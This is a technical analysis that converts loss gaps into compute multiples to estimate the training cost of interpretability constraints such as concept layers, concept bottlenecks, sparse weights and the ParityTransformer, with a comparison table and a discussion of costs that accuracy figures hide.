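With a = 0.06, about the value for ordinary left-to-right models in Madsen and colleagues' experiment, making up a 1% higher loss takes 1.2 times the compute, a 5% higher loss takes 2.3 times, and a 10% higher loss takes 4.9 times. Small differences in loss take a lot of compute to make up because a is small. A model that needs 8 times the compute to reach the same loss would have a loss about 13% higher at equal compute, and one that needs 100 times would have a loss about 32% higher.

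The exponent used to convert a difference in loss into a compute multiple has to come from the same kind of model and data. In the codebook experiment, a constrained model with 410 million parameters had a loss 14% higher than the unconstrained one. An exponent of 0.06 converts this into a compute multiple of 8.5. But an ordinary model with 160 million parameters had nearly the same loss as the constrained one, which suggests a multiple of only about 2.6 if both models were trained on the same amount of text.

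### What the concept layer's loss curves can show

Madsen and colleagues' experiment with small models should be the best place to apply this conversion, because it compares models with and without a concept layer on the same data. The concept layer takes about a quarter of the training computation in a model with a 200-million-parameter backbone and about 3% in Steerling-8B, calculated from the formulas and model sizes in their June 2026 report. If the layer had no effect on prediction, the compute multiple would be about 1.3 for the smaller model and 1.03 for the larger.

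The rest of the cost is harder to determine because the report shows the best losses on a chart whose vertical axis is labeled only at 3, 4 and 5. The text gives enough numbers to recover one of the four lines, the one for diffusion models with concepts. Its fitted power law has an exponent of 0.072 and gives a loss of 2.25 at Steerling-8B's compute, which implies a loss of 3.63 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone reads the ordinary diffusion line as 3.50 at that budget. With its exponent of 0.053, the compute multiple is (3.63/3.50)^(1/0.053), or 2.0. If the reading is off by 0.05 either way, the multiple could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.6, so a chart like this can't establish whether the extra compute is modest or considerable.

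The exponents are more precise. Taken literally, they imply that each tenfold increase in compute divides the multiple by about 1.5 for left-to-right models and 2.3 for diffusion models. A diffusion multiple of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs would then fall to about 0.2 at the compute used to train Steerling-8B, so training with the concept layer would take a fifth of the compute needed without it. The power law can't be extended that far, because it predicts that Steerling-8B should have reached its actual loss of 2.72 with about a fourteenth of the compute it used.

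The better forecast, from a curve with a floor, missed the loss by only 0.11. A difference of that size still equals the effect of using about 1.8 times the compute under the plain power law, or about 3 times if one allows for the curve flattening near its floor. This error could easily hide any loss added by the concept layer, so a good forecast doesn't show that the layer adds little.

The fitted floors are also inconclusive. For left-to-right models, the floor is 1.86 without concepts (90% interval 1.52 to 1.93) and 1.19 with them. In the June version, the interval with concepts ended at 1.36, clearly below the interval without them. In the August version, it runs from 0.49 to 1.59, so the two intervals overlap. The diffusion intervals overlap in both versions.

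There is also reason to doubt that the floors differ. For left-to-right models, the floor should reflect how unpredictable the text is, and both families trained on the same text. The residual lets the concept layer pass on its input unchanged, so adding the layer doesn't let the network predict better than a large enough ordinary network could. The lower floor probably arises because the long concept list holds back the small concept models most.

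For diffusion models, the floor depends heavily on how researchers estimate the loss. Madsen and colleagues tried four estimators on the same ordinary models and got floors from 1.9 to 3.4. They rightly point out that comparisons within a pair use the same estimator. But the loss exponent also ranged from 0.039 to 0.071, and a 5% gap corresponds to 3.5 times the compute at the lowest exponent and 2.0 times at the highest.

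Guide Labs earlier compared models with and without concepts at three sizes, using the same backbone for both. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same. According to the post, the concept models had no residual, yet the team later found that removing the residual clearly hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks may have been too insensitive to show the harm, since Madsen and colleagues say that ordinary accuracy scores are near random at about that scale and can't be used to tell designs apart.

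### The costs side by side

In the table, a matched baseline is a model trained on the same data in a similar way but without the constraint. A dash means the published results aren't enough to estimate a compute multiple.

| Method | Task and size | Cost in its own unit | Compute multiple | Matched baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy sets kept near their original meaning | Nine regression problems | No added error compared with tuning for accuracy alone | – | Only against other fuzzy models |
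| Joint concept bottleneck | 200 bird species | 2.4 points of accuracy | – | Yes |
| Sequential concept bottleneck | Knee X-rays | None; error 0.418 instead of 0.441 | – | Yes |
| Hard concept bottlenecks | PartImageNet, 158 classes | 67–68 points | – | Yes |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4.1 points | – | Yes |
| Polytopal network | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2.6 points | – (4.7 times the training time on small photographs) | Yes, but it starts from a trained network |
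| Coherence penalty | Small language model | 0.5 points | – (twice the time per pass) | Yes |
| Softmax linear units with normalisation | Text, up to 50 billion parameters | Equivalent to 0.95–1.05 times the size | About 1 | Yes |
| Monet's small experts | Text, 1.4 and 4 billion parameters | 0.6–0.9 points | Roughly 1.2–1.3 | Nearly the same size |
| Codebooks on attention | Wikipedia text, 410 million parameters | Loss of 2.74 instead of 2.41 | Roughly 2.6 | Yes |
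| Concept layer, small models | Text, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | Higher loss, shown on a chart | Unsettled | Yes, at similar compute |
| Steerling-8B | Seven benchmarks | 11% below the average of six models | – | No |
| ParityTransformer | Text, 1.3 billion and 200 million parameters | 6.7 and 9.4 times the text | About 8 and 14 | Yes, though one baseline stopped early |
| Sparse weights | Python code, up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 16 times smaller circuits at equal loss | 100–1,000 | Similar ability |

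The figure for Monet comes from comparing its two ordinary baselines. Tripling the size raised average accuracy by 3.6 points, so a gap of 0.6 to 0.9 points corresponds to about a 1.2- to 1.3-fold difference in size. Noise in the benchmarks could easily change this estimate.

Several of the methods that add the least compute or lose the least accuracy also enforce the least. Normalisation probably restored superposition after softmax linear units had suppressed it, and Monet's experts share parts. Methods with stricter rules, such as the ParityTransformer and models with sparse weights, lose more accuracy or need more compute. These rows also cover different kinds of readability, so a low multiple doesn't make a method the better choice.

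Madsen and colleagues used about 161,000 processor-hours for the main training run of Steerling-8B, which ran on 320 graphics processors for three weeks. The same run would take about 1.3 million processor-hours with a compute multiple of 8, and 16 million with a multiple of 100.

### Costs that accuracy hides

Labeling concepts takes extra compute, which compute multiples usually leave out. The FLOP figures for Steerling-8B include only the model's own training, but a separate annotator had to process the whole corpus of 1.8 billion documents. Reading a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so an annotator a tenth of the model's size would add about 3% to the total, as much as the concept layer adds. If engineers later changed the list of concepts, they would have to label the corpus again.

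Finding the right settings also takes compute. The classifier that needed seven full runs to find a suitable penalty used seven times as much compute as its final run alone. Small trial runs use less, but their results can fail to hold at full scale. Madsen and colleagues tested their schedule for hiding tokens on a smaller model, where it looked slightly better than the alternative. In the full run, the same schedule hid too many tokens and lowered the MMLU score.

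A design can require too much memory to train, however accurate it might be. Mack and colleagues calculated that ordinary learned dictionaries would enlarge their 1.3-billion-parameter model to 14.2 billion parameters in its three-level version. This version ran out of memory when they put a full copy on each processor, though they didn't try splitting the model between processors.

Saving memory can also make a model less readable. Compressing the directions of Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts from about 414 million numbers to 27 million did not hurt performance, but it lowered the concept contribution.

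Sparse weights increase the compute needed for training, which happens once, and slow down inference, which happens every time someone uses the model. Gao and colleagues attribute some of this inefficiency to their training method, which leaves many units dead, and expect better ways of reviving these units to help.

A constrained model can have nearly the same loss as a dense model and still do worse on a particular task. The large ParityTransformer with two extra training terms had almost the same loss as the dense model, but it scored 26.4% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, compared with 29.3% for the dense model. The version without the extra terms scored 31.1%, so adding them to improve the model's features may have lowered its score.

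### Why harder tasks can cost more

A constraint preserves accuracy if the information it removes doesn't affect the answer. Ten clinical measures are enough to grade arthritis on a four-point scale, so the bottleneck for knee X-rays didn't reduce accuracy. Forty body parts and components aren't enough to distinguish 158 classes of animals and objects, so the same kind of constraint eliminated most of the accuracy on that task, and the X-ray result would have been little help in predicting this.

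Small losses in accuracy at each step also add up over a long calculation. If an ordinary model gets each step right 99% of the time and a constrained one 98%, they perform almost the same on one-step questions. On a 50-step problem where every step must be right, the ordinary model succeeds 61% of the time and the constrained one 36%.

Steerling-8B's benchmark scores show a similar pattern. It roughly matched LLaDA, the most similar comparison model, on two easier tests, scoring 70.3% against 70.5% on HellaSwag and slightly higher on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. But it fell far behind in mathematics, scoring 8% against 31% on the harder of two tests. The models also differ in compute and training data, so these scores don't isolate the concept layer's effect, but they do show how averaging scores or selecting easier tests can make two models look closer than they are.

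A constant percentage gap in loss can take more compute to close as models improve. The power law above has no floor, but real loss curves flatten as they approach one. Suppose the floor is 1.86 and the loss above it falls as C^(−0.158), which gives a = 0.06 at a loss of 3.0. Reaching 3.0 from a loss 5% higher then takes 2.2 times the compute. Reaching 2.2 from a loss 5% higher takes 5.9 times the compute, because most of the remaining loss is unpredictability that no model can remove.

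Models also take more effort to read as their tasks become more complex. Gao and colleagues expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, complex behaviour in more capable models would involve extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They add that some of this behaviour may have no simple description, in which case extra compute would not make it readable.
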